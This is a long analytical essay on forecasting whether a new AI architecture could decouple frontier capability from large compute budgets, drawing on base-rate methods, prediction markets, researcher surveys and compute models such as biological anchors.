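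The main search and the final test took at most about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or a week on eight H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed. A university could afford this, and three of the four first-listed researchers work at universities. But the agents could change only the part of the model that stores and retrieves information from the text, so they could not have found a different way of learning, which Byrnes thinks is missing. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends automated search to training data and training algorithms, so later systems may have more freedom.

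Automated research could still favour the largest companies. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the number of improved designs rose almost in proportion to the number of experiments. If that holds for more important discoveries, whoever has the most chips will make the most discoveries. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that human researchers can also test more ideas when they have more compute. Liu and colleagues also depended on access to OpenAI's model. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers would have better agents as well as more chips.

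### Whether the largest companies would switch

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that a new method would not hold back the leading laboratories for long. He thinks the laboratories will not risk much on alternatives while language models keep improving with scale. If that improvement stops, he expects them to spend a few months testing the alternatives they already know about, then scale up whichever works. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but Alexander attributes most of that time to building larger systems. Those systems now exist, so a laboratory could give a new method enormous amounts of compute almost at once.

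This is a good argument about who would exploit a discovery. It also suggests that outsiders have a chance to make the discovery, because laboratories that ignore alternatives while scaling works are less likely to find the next architecture themselves. But laboratories don't always ignore alternatives. Google researchers developed the transformer while older translation systems were still improving, and the company adopted it because it was better and cheaper. Trying it took only a few days on eight chips, and laboratories can still run many experiments of that size without slowing their main projects.

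Alexander's estimate of a few months seems optimistic. A new method might run badly on existing chips, and a company would have to rewrite much of its training software and repeat years of tuning. Google won the ImageNet contest two years after AlexNet. The transformer went from eight chips to a 512-core cluster in 17 months, though its developers had to work out how to train at that scale along the way. A modern developer can move faster when the change is modest, as MiniMax did when it changed its attention design twice in about a year.

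The argument also assumes that the laboratories already know about the successful method. Krizhevsky's and Vaswani's teams both published their methods, so neither case shows what happens when an inventor keeps a method secret. OpenAI tried to keep the method behind its first reasoning model secret, and DeepSeek came close to matching the model within months. But OpenAI had shown customers what the model could do, and DeepSeek already knew how to build large language models. An unfamiliar learning algorithm from a company with no public product could take much longer to copy.

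### Well-funded new laboratories

An outsider can now raise far more money than Krizhevsky had. Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet, co-founded Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI in 2024. By April 2025 the company had raised about $3 billion without releasing a product. At $2 per H100-hour, a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $700 million, so $3 billion could in theory pay for several.

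Pathway, Sapient and Subquadratic have published more about their ideas, but none has matched a frontier model while using less training compute. LeCun has left Meta to start a company that develops world models.

Investment of this size could help a new company overtake OpenAI or Anthropic without making AI less dependent on the owners of data centres. For example, Safe Superintelligence agreed in 2025 to use Google's TPUs. If its method worked, it would have the best model, but Google would still own the chips.

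### When an outsider could stay ahead

The model of capability used earlier, k·log F + b, helps to show what an outsider would need. Suppose a small developer has compute c and a new method with a return to compute of k′ and a quality of b′. A large developer has compute C and still uses the old method. The small developer leads if

k′·log c + b′ > k·log C + b

The method must therefore work very well with little compute. The large developer leads by k′·log(C/c) once it adopts the method. So unless k′ is small, the small developer leads only until its rivals have learned the method and trained a model with it.

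Training would not delay them much. A company with 100,000 H100s, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, could repeat a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half, or one ten times as large in about two weeks. The small developer's lead would depend mostly on how hard the method was to discover, understand and adapt to the large company's systems.

AlexNet and the transformer both worked well on small machines. Both also improved greatly with more compute, and their inventors made them easy to copy. As expected under these conditions, neither gave a small developer a lasting lead.

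These are only two cases, and researchers remember the methods partly because they scaled so well. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites the AI researcher Rich Sutton's broader observation that breakthroughs have more often come from simple methods that can use more compute than from building human knowledge into a system. His observation makes a small k′ less likely, but like the record of past efficiency gains, it comes from a period when compute kept getting cheaper.

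A method that gained little from extra compute but was easy to copy would give the small developer no lasting advantage. That would disappoint its investors, but it would do the most to separate capability from the largest owners. A method that was hard to copy would protect the inventor's lead and leave everyone else dependent on one new owner. It might also fail the test defined at the start, because no second organisation could reproduce the result in time.

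Large companies can also buy a method they can't copy, as Google did when it bought the company behind AlexNet. An inventor could refuse to sell, and companies would have little time to make an offer in Byrnes's scenario, in which a small group reaches superhuman ability before others notice. If progress were slower, the inventor would need more chips to stay ahead of imitators, and would probably have to rent them from one of its largest competitors.

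## Forecasting from how often such breaks have happened

Nobody can inspect an architecture that does not exist yet, so some forecasters count how often breaks of a similar size have happened before. The arithmetic is simple, but the answer depends heavily on what they count as a break and what they assumed before counting.

### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander's May 2026 post in Astral Codex Ten is mainly about people who dismiss AI risk because they think language models need a "new paradigm" first. He replies that a new paradigm could arrive quite soon. He lists the landmark discoveries behind today's models as neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human ratings in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years has an even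 chance of lasting T more. The chance that it ends within the next t years is

t/(t + T)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of another break as large is 3/(9 + 3), or 25 per cent, within three years and 50 per cent within nine. Deep learning broke through sixteen years ago, so the chance of another break that large reaches 25 per cent after a little over five years.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the same formula in 1993. He argued that if you come across something at no special moment, you are equally likely to be at any point in its life, so half the time you are in the first half. The physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that this works only for someone who does not know the thing's age. Once you know it, your prediction depends on how long you thought such things last, and Gott's formula is correct for only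 one such belief. Caves would use it only when nothing is known about the time scales involved. In 1996 Gott applied it to the Chicago White Sox, who had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. They won in 2005. The formula had given them a 10 per cent chance of winning by then, while treating them as one of about 30 equal teams gave 26 per cent.

A better justification comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*. Suppose breaks arrive at a constant yearly rate k that nobody knows, and every value from zero to some maximum K seems equally likely at first. For a given k, the chance of T years without a break is e^(−kT). The average over all values of k is

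(1 − e^(−KT))/(KT)

which is close to 1/(KT) once KT is large. The chance that a quiet period of T years lasts another t years is then T/(T + t), which is Lindy's law. Each quiet year makes a low rate more likely, so the expected wait gets longer even though research is going on exactly as before.

This derivation also shows when the law fails. If we knew the rate, the expected wait would stay the same no matter how many years passed without a break. If we were sure that the rate was above some minimum, the expected wait would eventually stop getting longer. It would also stop getting longer if the rate rose exponentially, which could happen if the amount of research did.

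Alexander presents Lindy's law as a default for people who know almost nothing about a process. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he uses it to argue that the rapid improvement of AI since 2019 will probably continue, with only a 22 per cent chance of ending within two years. He also says that understanding the process is better, and that he doesn't know what the law's probability distribution would mean for AI. Forecasters know something about AI research, such as what experiments cost and how long new chips take to develop, so the law is at best a starting point.

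### Laplace's rule and a constant rate

Under Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n trials without a success is 1/(n + 2). If each of the nine years since the transformer is a trial and none has produced a comparable break, the chance for next year is 1/11. The chance of three more years without a break is 10/11 × 11/12 × 12/13 = 10/13, so the chance of a break within three years is 3/13, or 23 per cent. With monthly trials it is 24.8 per cent, almost the same as under Lindy's law. The two rules give similar figures because they make nearly the same assumption about the unknown rate, so their agreement is not independent support for 25 per cent.

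A third method assumes that the past rate will continue. From 2010, when deep learning began, to 2024, there were two breaks, the transformer and reasoning models. At two every fourteen years, the chance of at least one in the next three years is 1 − e^(−3/7), or 35 per cent. This is a little high because the period ends on a break, and extending it to 2026 gives 31 per cent. Two events are also far too few to estimate the rate reliably. A 90 per cent confidence interval for the rate gives a three-year chance anywhere from 7 to 74 per cent.

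Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, explains why Laplace's rule is unsuitable for ambitious research. He was estimating when AI would be able to do virtually any mental task as well as a person, at no greater cost. Applied from the field's beginning in 1956, the rule gives a 20 per cent chance by 2036. But it also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50 per cent chance of success in their first year and a 91 per cent chance in their first ten. Davidson replaces the 50 per cent with a figure based on how long comparable projects have taken, which lowers his central estimate for 2036 to 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent.

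The same correction matters here. In the simplest version of Davidson's framework, the chance of a break within t years works out as

t/(m + n + t)

where n is the number of quiet years so far and m is the median wait, in years, that a forecaster would have expected at the start. Lindy's law sets m to zero and Laplace's rule sets it to one. In 2017 hardly anyone would have given even odds that something as important as the transformer would appear within a year. A forecaster who expected a wait of seven years, the gap between deep learning and the transformer, gets 3/19, or 16 per cent, for the next three years. One who expected twenty years gets 9 per cent. These seem more reasonable than 25 per cent, although any choice of m is a judgement.

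### What counts as a break

The result depends even more on which discovery counts as the last break. The table applies Lindy's law to the four most recent discoveries on Alexander's list. Five years is roughly the time left before the deadline for the event defined at the start.

| Last break | Years since | Chance of another in 3 years | Chance of another in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning | 16 | 16% | 24% |
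| Transformer | 9 | 25% | 36% |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings | 4 | 43% | 56% |
| Reasoning models | 2 | 60% | 71% |

All four rows can be reasonable at once because they forecast different things. A 60 per cent chance of something as important as reasoning models is compatible with a 16 per cent chance of something as important as deep learning. It would be a mistake to apply the probability in the last row to the kind of discovery described in the first.

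The list was also written with hindsight, so it includes only discoveries that led to today's language models and leaves out methods that looked revolutionary and then faded. It may also overrepresent recent advances, which people remember more easily. A list written in 2060 might keep only one of the last three entries, so the gaps of 43, 7, 5 and 2 years between the last five may exaggerate how much discoveries have sped up.

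### Jumps in other technologies

Since AI offers so few cases, we can also look at other technologies. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, searched for abrupt jumps in technological progress. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

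AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. It found ten events that clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. On average, a trend had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a clear jump of more than a century.

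Even that low rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers searched for jumps. According to AI Impacts (2019), they collected about ninety suggestions, many from public questions on Facebook and Quora. Discover reported that they offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. The researchers call their results a loose upper bound. Some trends may have had jumps outside the period studied, but this seems a smaller problem than choosing trends because they appeared to contain jumps.

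It would still be wrong to use 0.1 per cent a year as the chance of a break in AI. The compute needed usually falls threefold each year, so a jump equal to a century of progress would mean a reduction by a factor of about 10^47. The event's hundredfold reduction equals only about four years of progress, and AI Impacts requires ten years for even a moderate jump. Neither AlexNet nor any advance in computer chess between 1984 and 2018 meets that threshold. So the study suggests that enormous jumps are rare, but it provides little evidence about jumps of the size that matters here.

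Its findings about which trends jump are more useful. Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the uncertain ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives examples. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles high when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first transatlantic telegraph was much faster than ships for short messages, but it transmitted so slowly that a ship would have delivered anything over about 1,400 words sooner. Similarly, a new architecture is more likely to jump ahead on one puzzle benchmark than on an index that combines many tests.

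Grace also found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the jump and 5.7 afterwards. Such a change in rate resembles a conceptual break more closely than a single jump does. Grace warns that the observation about rate changes was quick and needs checking.

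Byrnes concedes that such jumps are rare. His counterexamples include the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which moves some of the wood to where players usually hit the ball. These examples show that people can overlook a good idea for years, but a few cases chosen because they were surprising can't show how often this happens. Only one of them, the nuclear chain reaction, is also among AI Impacts' ten large jumps. It doesn't fit the idea of a small group well, because building the first bombs cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

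Some jumps could have been predicted from earlier progress. Aeroplanes improved for sixteen years before one could cross the Atlantic without stopping, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best ships. The speed record for crossing the ocean jumped in 1919, as anyone following the range and speed of aircraft could have predicted. If a new learning method improves in the same way, its results in small experiments would be a better guide than any base rate.

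### Whether the rate is rising

Alexander thinks the wait predicted by Lindy's law is too long. Easy discoveries run out, but he argues that fields usually gain enough researchers to keep the time between advances about the same. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and AI systems are starting to do some of the research.

We can account for growth in research effort by counting researcher-years instead of calendar years. Suppose the number of researchers has grown by 20 per cent a year since 2017 and continues to do so. The next three years would then contain 47 per cent of all the research done from 2017 to the end of those three years, so Lindy's law would give a 47 per cent chance of a break instead of 25 per cent. If AI systems also doubled researchers' output from now on, the chance would be 64 per cent. In Davidson's forecast, counting research effort or compute instead of years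 similarly raised the estimates by a factor of two to four.

But the total number of AI researchers may be the wrong thing to count. If Alexander is right that the leading laboratories avoid risky alternatives for now, most of the new researchers are working on transformers. The estimate would return to 25 per cent if work on real alternatives had stayed constant since 2017, and would be 15 per cent if that work had shrunk by 10 per cent a year and kept shrinking.

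The automated searches described earlier are similarly limited because they could not look for a different way of learning. Running them a thousand times faster would produce many more small improvements to attention but would not necessarily make a break more likely.

There are also signs that easy discoveries are running out. Testing new methods takes increasing amounts of compute, and after nine years the leading open models still haven't fully replaced attention. But some experiments have only recently become affordable. At $2 per H100-hour, 10^24 FLOP, the central estimate for thirty years of brain activity, costs about $1.4 million. If chip performance per dollar has improved 1.4 times each year, the same compute would have cost about $40 million ten years ago. If a brain-like method needs experiments of that size, earlier failures to find one are weaker evidence than they seem.

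Growth in research probably raises the chance somewhat, but doubling it would be hard to justify without evidence that many more people are working on methods that could replace the transformer.

### From a new architecture to less dependence

A new architecture might not make AI less dependent on compute, and none of the estimates so far account for this. The chance of a break has to be multiplied by the chance that such a break would reduce that dependence.

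The three main breaks since 2010 give little reason to expect a new architecture to separate capability from particular hardware and owners. AlexNet needed only two graphics cards, but deep learning made larger computers worth paying for, and the transformer increased the gains from adding compute. Reasoning models are a less clear case because they replaced some training compute with more compute for each answer, but developers still moved to larger training runs.

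If none of the three reduced the dependence, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/5 that the next one will. Combined with Lindy's 25 per cent, this gives 5 per cent for the next three years. The calculation is only an illustration, and the result changes a good deal with the inputs:

| Assumptions | Chance of a break in 3 years | Chance that it reduces dependence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 25% | 1/5 | 5% |
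| Median wait of 20 years expected in 2017 | 9% | 1/5 | 2% |
| Research growing by 20% a year | 47% | 1/5 | 9% |
| Only deep learning and the transformer count as breaks | 25% | 1/4 | 6% |
| Reasoning models also count as a break | 60% | 1/5 | 12% |
| Reasoning models count, and did reduce dependence | 60% | 2/5 | 24% |

The starting case is slightly inconsistent because it leaves out reasoning models when measuring the time since the last break but includes them when assessing the effects of past breaks. The fourth and fifth rows correct this in opposite ways and give 6 and 12 per cent. But the 12 per cent is for a break that may be no bigger than reasoning models, which did not come close to letting a small developer match the frontier on a hundredth of the compute.

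The fraction 1/5 is also mostly an assumption. Laplace's rule gives 1/2 with no cases at all, and three cases have lowered that only to 1/5. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, gives that assumption less weight and produces 1/8, which would reduce the starting case to 3 per cent.

The three cases may also be misleading. Alexander says past paradigms were useful because they let developers keep turning more compute into better results. If developers adopt new methods for that reason, the next successful one will probably do the same, and 1/5 is too high. But a list of methods that large companies adopted would leave out any that mainly helped people with small computers. The cases also come from a period of rapidly growing budgets. If chips or electricity became the limit, researchers would have more reason to seek methods that need less compute, and 1/5 could be too low.

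The event defined at the start is harder to achieve than anything in the table. If one in three breaks that reduced the dependence were large enough to qualify, the 5 per cent would fall to less than 2. The three-year figures are probably the right ones to use even though five years remain, because a new method would need perhaps two years to reach the frontier. That allowance would be unnecessary if the method had already been published but nobody had yet tried it at a large enough scale, as happened with deep learning.

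## Forecasting from experts, markets and compute models

Surveys and prediction markets can draw on what researchers know about current methods, which a count of past breaks leaves out. Compute models can extrapolate from measured trends. But few of these forecasts cover how much compute a new method would need, so most are only indirect evidence about whether AI could do without the largest data centres.

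### A bet on the transformer

By October 2022, Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Jonathan Frankle of Harvard had made a public bet about the transformer's future. According to *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market on the bet, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" holds "the state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked tasks" in language processing on 1 January 2027, and Rush wins otherwise.

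Rush chose his side partly because S4, an early state-space model, had done well on several tasks, and partly because he wanted to believe that someone in a small laboratory could still invent something radically new. But he told the Stanford linguist Chris Potts in a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast that he already expected to lose. He thought that developers of very large models would avoid major changes because they have to plan years ahead, and that the hardware lottery could keep favouring the transformer. Both are reasons to doubt that companies would adopt a better architecture even if one existed.

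Forecasters have disagreed about the result. On the forecasting site Metaculus, will_aldred and elifland asked almost the same question in *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*. In October 2024, 13 forecasters gave transformers a 72 per cent chance. The figure was 90 per cent by September 2025, with 16 forecasters, and 98 per cent in November, with 19. Traders on Manifold, who bet with play money, gave only 56 per cent in August 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

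The difference in wording should have pushed the figures the other way, because the Metaculus question is about "transformer models" while anything transformer-like counts for the bet. Thin trading probably explains part of the gap. Manifold's market gained only three traders in those eight months, and traders have little to gain from correcting a price in play money. Uncertainty about hybrids may explain more of it. One trader asked whether a mixture of attention and state-space layers would count, and the terms do not settle it. Another reported Rush's view that a mixture-of-experts model is a transformer as long as its experts are. In 2022, Rush was unsure whether diffusion models that use attention would count, and said he would have to ask Frankle.

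The evidence favours Frankle. All eleven leading open-weight models in the Alibaba survey described earlier can still look up individual tokens. Among closed models, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that GPT-5.6's response time on long texts grows with the square of their length, as it would with ordinary attention. Metaculus's 98 per cent therefore looks more accurate than Manifold's 64, provided the two men count hybrids as transformer-like.

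Whoever wins the bet, the result will be weak evidence about how much compute frontier AI needs. Rush would win if a state-space model trained with 10^27 FLOP took the lead on the last day of 2026, but frontier AI would need as many chips as before. Frankle would win if a new learning method brought an ordinary transformer to the frontier with a thousandth of the usual FLOP, even though AI would then depend far less on training compute.

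More precise wording does not solve this problem. In Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a hybrid counts as a transformer only if attention makes up more than half, by parameters, of the layers that pass information between tokens. Linear attention counts as attention but Mamba does not, although their formulas are very similar, so a small change in design could reverse the result. The price fell from 51 per cent at the start of February 2026 to 44 per cent three weeks later, which may reflect only a few trades.

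Two other markets, both on Manifold, have deadlines a year later. *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* gave a 15 per cent chance that they will. *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* implied a 37 per cent chance that the best model will not be transformer-like. Both estimates could be right, since one unusual model could lead while most others remained transformers. The markets had six and ten traders respectively, so neither deserves much weight.

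### What surveys have asked

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. The society's outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, led the report, which covered 17 topics, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). The panel of 24 researchers also surveyed 475 people, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. About 67 per cent of respondents were academics and 19 per cent worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Asked whether scaling up current approaches would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), 76 per cent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

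The 76 per cent figure is a share of respondents, not the probability they gave that scaling will fail. Someone who gave scaling a 40 per cent chance and someone who gave it 1 per cent could both have chosen "unlikely". The question also covered all current approaches, although The Decoder's headline mentions only language models. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so respondents had seen at most a few months of reasoning models. Some may have considered those models a new approach and others more scaling.

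The Decoder reports that 60 per cent of respondents expected at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking to be symbolic, meaning they work with explicit facts and rules. This answer comes a little closer to a forecast about hardware, because many symbolic programs run well on ordinary processors. But a developer can also combine symbolic search with a huge neural network, and a search through many possible answers can use any amount of compute.

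The survey results therefore do not show how much compute a new method would need. The chapter on ethics and safety in AAAI (2025) says that the scale and cost of the leading models keep universities from developing them. It lists as an open question whether this is "only a temporary situation where scale will start to matter less."

CSET surveyed more than 400 AI researchers about compute and concluded in *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI?* that talent is probably a bigger constraint than compute for most of them. The survey is useful evidence about ordinary research projects, but weaker evidence about efforts to build the best model in the world, which most researchers are not attempting.

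### Needing a new method and needing less compute

Doubting that language models will reach general intelligence is not enough reason to expect something cheaper to replace them, though doubters often do. LeCun's world models, for example, are a new approach, but they learn from enormous amounts of video. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a proof that the computation attention requires must grow with the square of the text's length, unless a basic conjecture in complexity theory is false. This is a good reason to want a successor for very long texts, but it gives little reason to expect cheaper training, since attention took only a few per cent of the training compute in the Llama example.

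One commenter who replied to Byrnes in 2025 estimated that if AI reaches general intelligence before 2035, there is about a 65 per cent chance that language models, including those trained further by trial and error, will be the main route. This was a rough guess, but the commenter found it hard to imagine going above 90 per cent or below 30.

That leaves about 35 per cent for other routes. The commenter gave only about 3 per cent to a scenario in which a small team with less compute than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. The extreme speed required explains some of the gap between the two estimates. The commenter also expected new abilities to appear first on large amounts of compute, partly because of how language models have developed.

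A forecaster can therefore be confident that AI needs a new method and still, without contradiction, think decoupling is unlikely, because someone must also find the method in time and the method must use much less compute.

### How compute models work

Compute models forecast when AI will reach a certain ability by comparing the compute that ability requires with the compute developers will have. The best known comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report for Open Philanthropy. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) explains the model and reviews its record.

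Cotra began with the amount of compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using the methods of 2020. Nobody knew this amount, so she took several biological comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a weight. Some started from the computing done by one human brain. The highest covered every animal brain in evolutionary history, which came to more than 10^40 FLOP. She then projected how fast developers' effective compute would grow:

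E = C × A

C is physical training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency compared with a base year. If methods are ten times as efficient as in 2020, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 10^26. If C grows by a factor c each year and A by a factor a, effective compute reaches G times its starting value after

t = log G / log(c·a)

years. Cotra's forecast for AGI centred on the 2050s. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a model of AI takeoff that added feedback. As AI systems do more of the research on chips and algorithms, both improve faster, and the next system arrives sooner. This moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

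Cotra divided algorithmic progress into steady improvement and a chance of a breakthrough that would make an impossible training run feasible. A conceptual break belongs in the second category, but its probability can't be estimated from the trend in past efficiency. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made a related objection that he expected a change of paradigm that no figure for algorithmic progress could capture, much as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but many people could in 1920. Scott Alexander judges in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that no such change has happened yet, and he considers reasoning models too small a change to qualify.

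### What a thousandfold gain would do

If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A sudden 1,000-fold gain in efficiency would then equal about 2.6 years of ordinary progress at a frontier laboratory (log 1,000 / log 15), a small change in a forecast that covers several decades.

The same gain is worth more to a small developer with a fixed budget. If chips do 1.4 times as much work per dollar each year, the developer's effective compute grows only 4.2-fold a year, and a 1,000-fold increase would normally take 4.8 years. The new method would provide that increase immediately. About $700,000 of H100 time would match a training run the size of Grok 4's, which would have cost about $700 million with the old method.

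Whether this narrows the gap between the small and large developers in the table depends on how much the large one gains. The small developer has 5 × 10^23 FLOP and the large one has 5 × 10^26.

| Small developer's gain | Large developer's gain | Small developer's effective compute | Large developer's effective compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000× | 1,000× | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^29 | 1,000 |
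| 1,000× | 10× | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^27 | 10 |
| 1,000× | 10,000× | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^30 | 10,000 |

The small developer gets the same model in every row, but it narrows the gap with the large developer only in the second. A compute model with a single value of A cannot distinguish these cases. In a compute model that follows the largest training runs, the second row would appear as a tenfold gain, equal to about ten months of progress. That would make it look like the smallest advance, even though it did the most for small developers.

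Compute models can help forecast how ordinary progress spreads if they treat costs and budgets separately. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) projected that effective compute could reach about a million times the amount used to train GPT-4. It expected rising costs to leave only a few companies at the frontier, while cheaper chips and better methods quickly spread older abilities to others.

### Where biological anchors went wrong

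Alexander bases his review on a 2025 assessment of Davidson's model by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold, somewhat faster than they had expected. Roughly three-quarters of the error, on a logarithmic scale, came from underestimating improvements in methods, which became 3 times as efficient each year instead of the expected 1.3 times.

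Such an error matters a great deal when the gap is wide. If AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, constant growth would reach that level in about 2042 at 3.6-fold a year and in about 2032 at 10.7-fold. Davidson's model gave 2030 when Crox put Epoch AI's figures into it.

Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers cannot directly optimise for something nobody has built. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. Even without her adjustment, using the study's rate in the simple calculation would have moved the date only to about 2038. AlexNet's accuracy had become an easy target, and measurements on such targets tend to understate progress at the frontier.

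Others think this explanation is too generous. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the hard part was estimating how much compute AGI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Alexander replies in effect that the highest and lowest anchors cancelled out, leaving the average close to the most plausible one, though he admits this may have been luck. Nobody can settle this until someone builds AGI and we know how much compute it took.

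In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one critic suggests that social pressure may have shaped Cotra's forecast, and that if she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have changed other inputs to keep the date respectable. Alexander answers that no other study of algorithmic progress was available to her. The critic points out that when Cotra later shortened her forecast, she made about five changes, and none was a simple increase in that rate. The model could evidently produce other dates, which is a reason to distrust its precise ones whether or not social pressure had any effect.

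Biological anchors predicted that AI would keep improving through more effective compute, and this has held up well. Methods improved far faster than Cotra expected, yet developers used more physical compute than ever over the same years, so greater efficiency may not free AI from large data centres.

### CSET's forecast of a slowdown

The calculation in the CSET forecast mentioned at the start proved right, but the forecast's conclusion proved wrong. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) started from an OpenAI estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year. At constant prices, a run on that trend would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, this would happen by May 2027. The supply of chips would run out sooner, because by the end of 2025 a single run would need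 every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break well before 2026, and it did. On the old trend, the largest training run would have reached the size of Grok 4's in about September 2022, almost three years before xAI released the model. Lohn and Musser also estimated that a hypothetical GPT-4, a hundred times the size of GPT-3, would take about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is about twice what the real GPT-4 took.

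They were wrong to expect that compute would then matter much less. They thought progress would depend more on better algorithms and on specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took only a few weeks to train on 16 TPUs. Instead, growth in compute settled at about fivefold a year, still fast enough to drive much of the progress in AI. They had also called congestion between processors arguably the main obstacle to larger models, but engineers have since connected far more chips than the 4,480 in their example. CSET continued to expect a slowdown for some time, and its *Summary of Scaling AI* reported that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing.

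The argument that compute scaling will slow now has better evidence than earlier versions did. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build and one costing $10–30 billion takes two to three. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, its share of new chips will double every year, which cannot last. Money has not run short yet. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

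A slowdown in the growth of training compute, even if correctly forecast, would not imply that capability will separate from particular hardware and owners. If training runs stopped growing tomorrow, the largest developers would still have the most compute and probably the best models.

### Questions that would measure decoupling

A better forecasting question would measure compute directly, whatever the architecture is called. A few existing markets have useful features. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* was about a change as large as the one from recurrent networks to transformers, and its creator said in advance how to settle a close result. Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* requires the new architecture to bring a major improvement, such as much higher performance from the same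 amount of training data. It stood at 46 per cent, but only three people had traded on it.

Three new questions would come closer to what matters here. One would track the gap between cheap models and the frontier:

> On 31 December 2028, how many points on the Epoch Capabilities Index will separate the best model from the best model trained with at most 1% of the compute of the largest training run with a public estimate? The compute of any teacher model counts toward the 1%.

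In December 2025 the gap was about seven points, if DeepSeek-V3.2 had no large teacher. A fall below three points would be strong evidence that capability was decoupling from training compute, whether because of a new architecture, better data or a different way of learning. A gap that stayed near seven would show that small developers had only kept pace.

A second question could detect a new method before anyone used it at the frontier:

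> Before 1 January 2029, will two independent groups publish matched training runs, with transformer budgets from 10^20 to 10^23 FLOP, in which a new method reduces the compute needed at least tenfold at the largest budget and at least twentyfold at the smallest?

A tenfold gain is far smaller than the event defined at the start requires, but it would change with compute in the right way, shrinking as compute grows. The largest transformer run would cost about $140,000 at $2 per H100-hour, so a university could check the result.

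Neither of these covers the cost of experiments. A third question would include it:

> Before 1 January 2030, will a developer release a model within three points of the best on the same index after spending at most $70 million on computing in the previous two years, including all experiments, and without training on a larger model's outputs?

A final run at today's limit of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $7 million. The question allows ten times that amount because OpenAI's total research computing in 2024 cost about ten times as much as its final runs. An auditor would have to inspect the developer's accounts and training data, so this question would be the hardest to settle.

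Prediction markets are badly suited to events this unlikely. Suppose the price implies a 5 per cent chance and a trader thinks the true figure is 2 per cent. Betting against the event costs 95 cents and pays a dollar if the event doesn't happen, so the expected profit is about 3 per cent, and the trader may have to wait years for it. Few people would bother, so the price could stay wrong. Repeating the first question every year would avoid much of this problem, because forecasters would have a new number to predict each time even if no break occurred.
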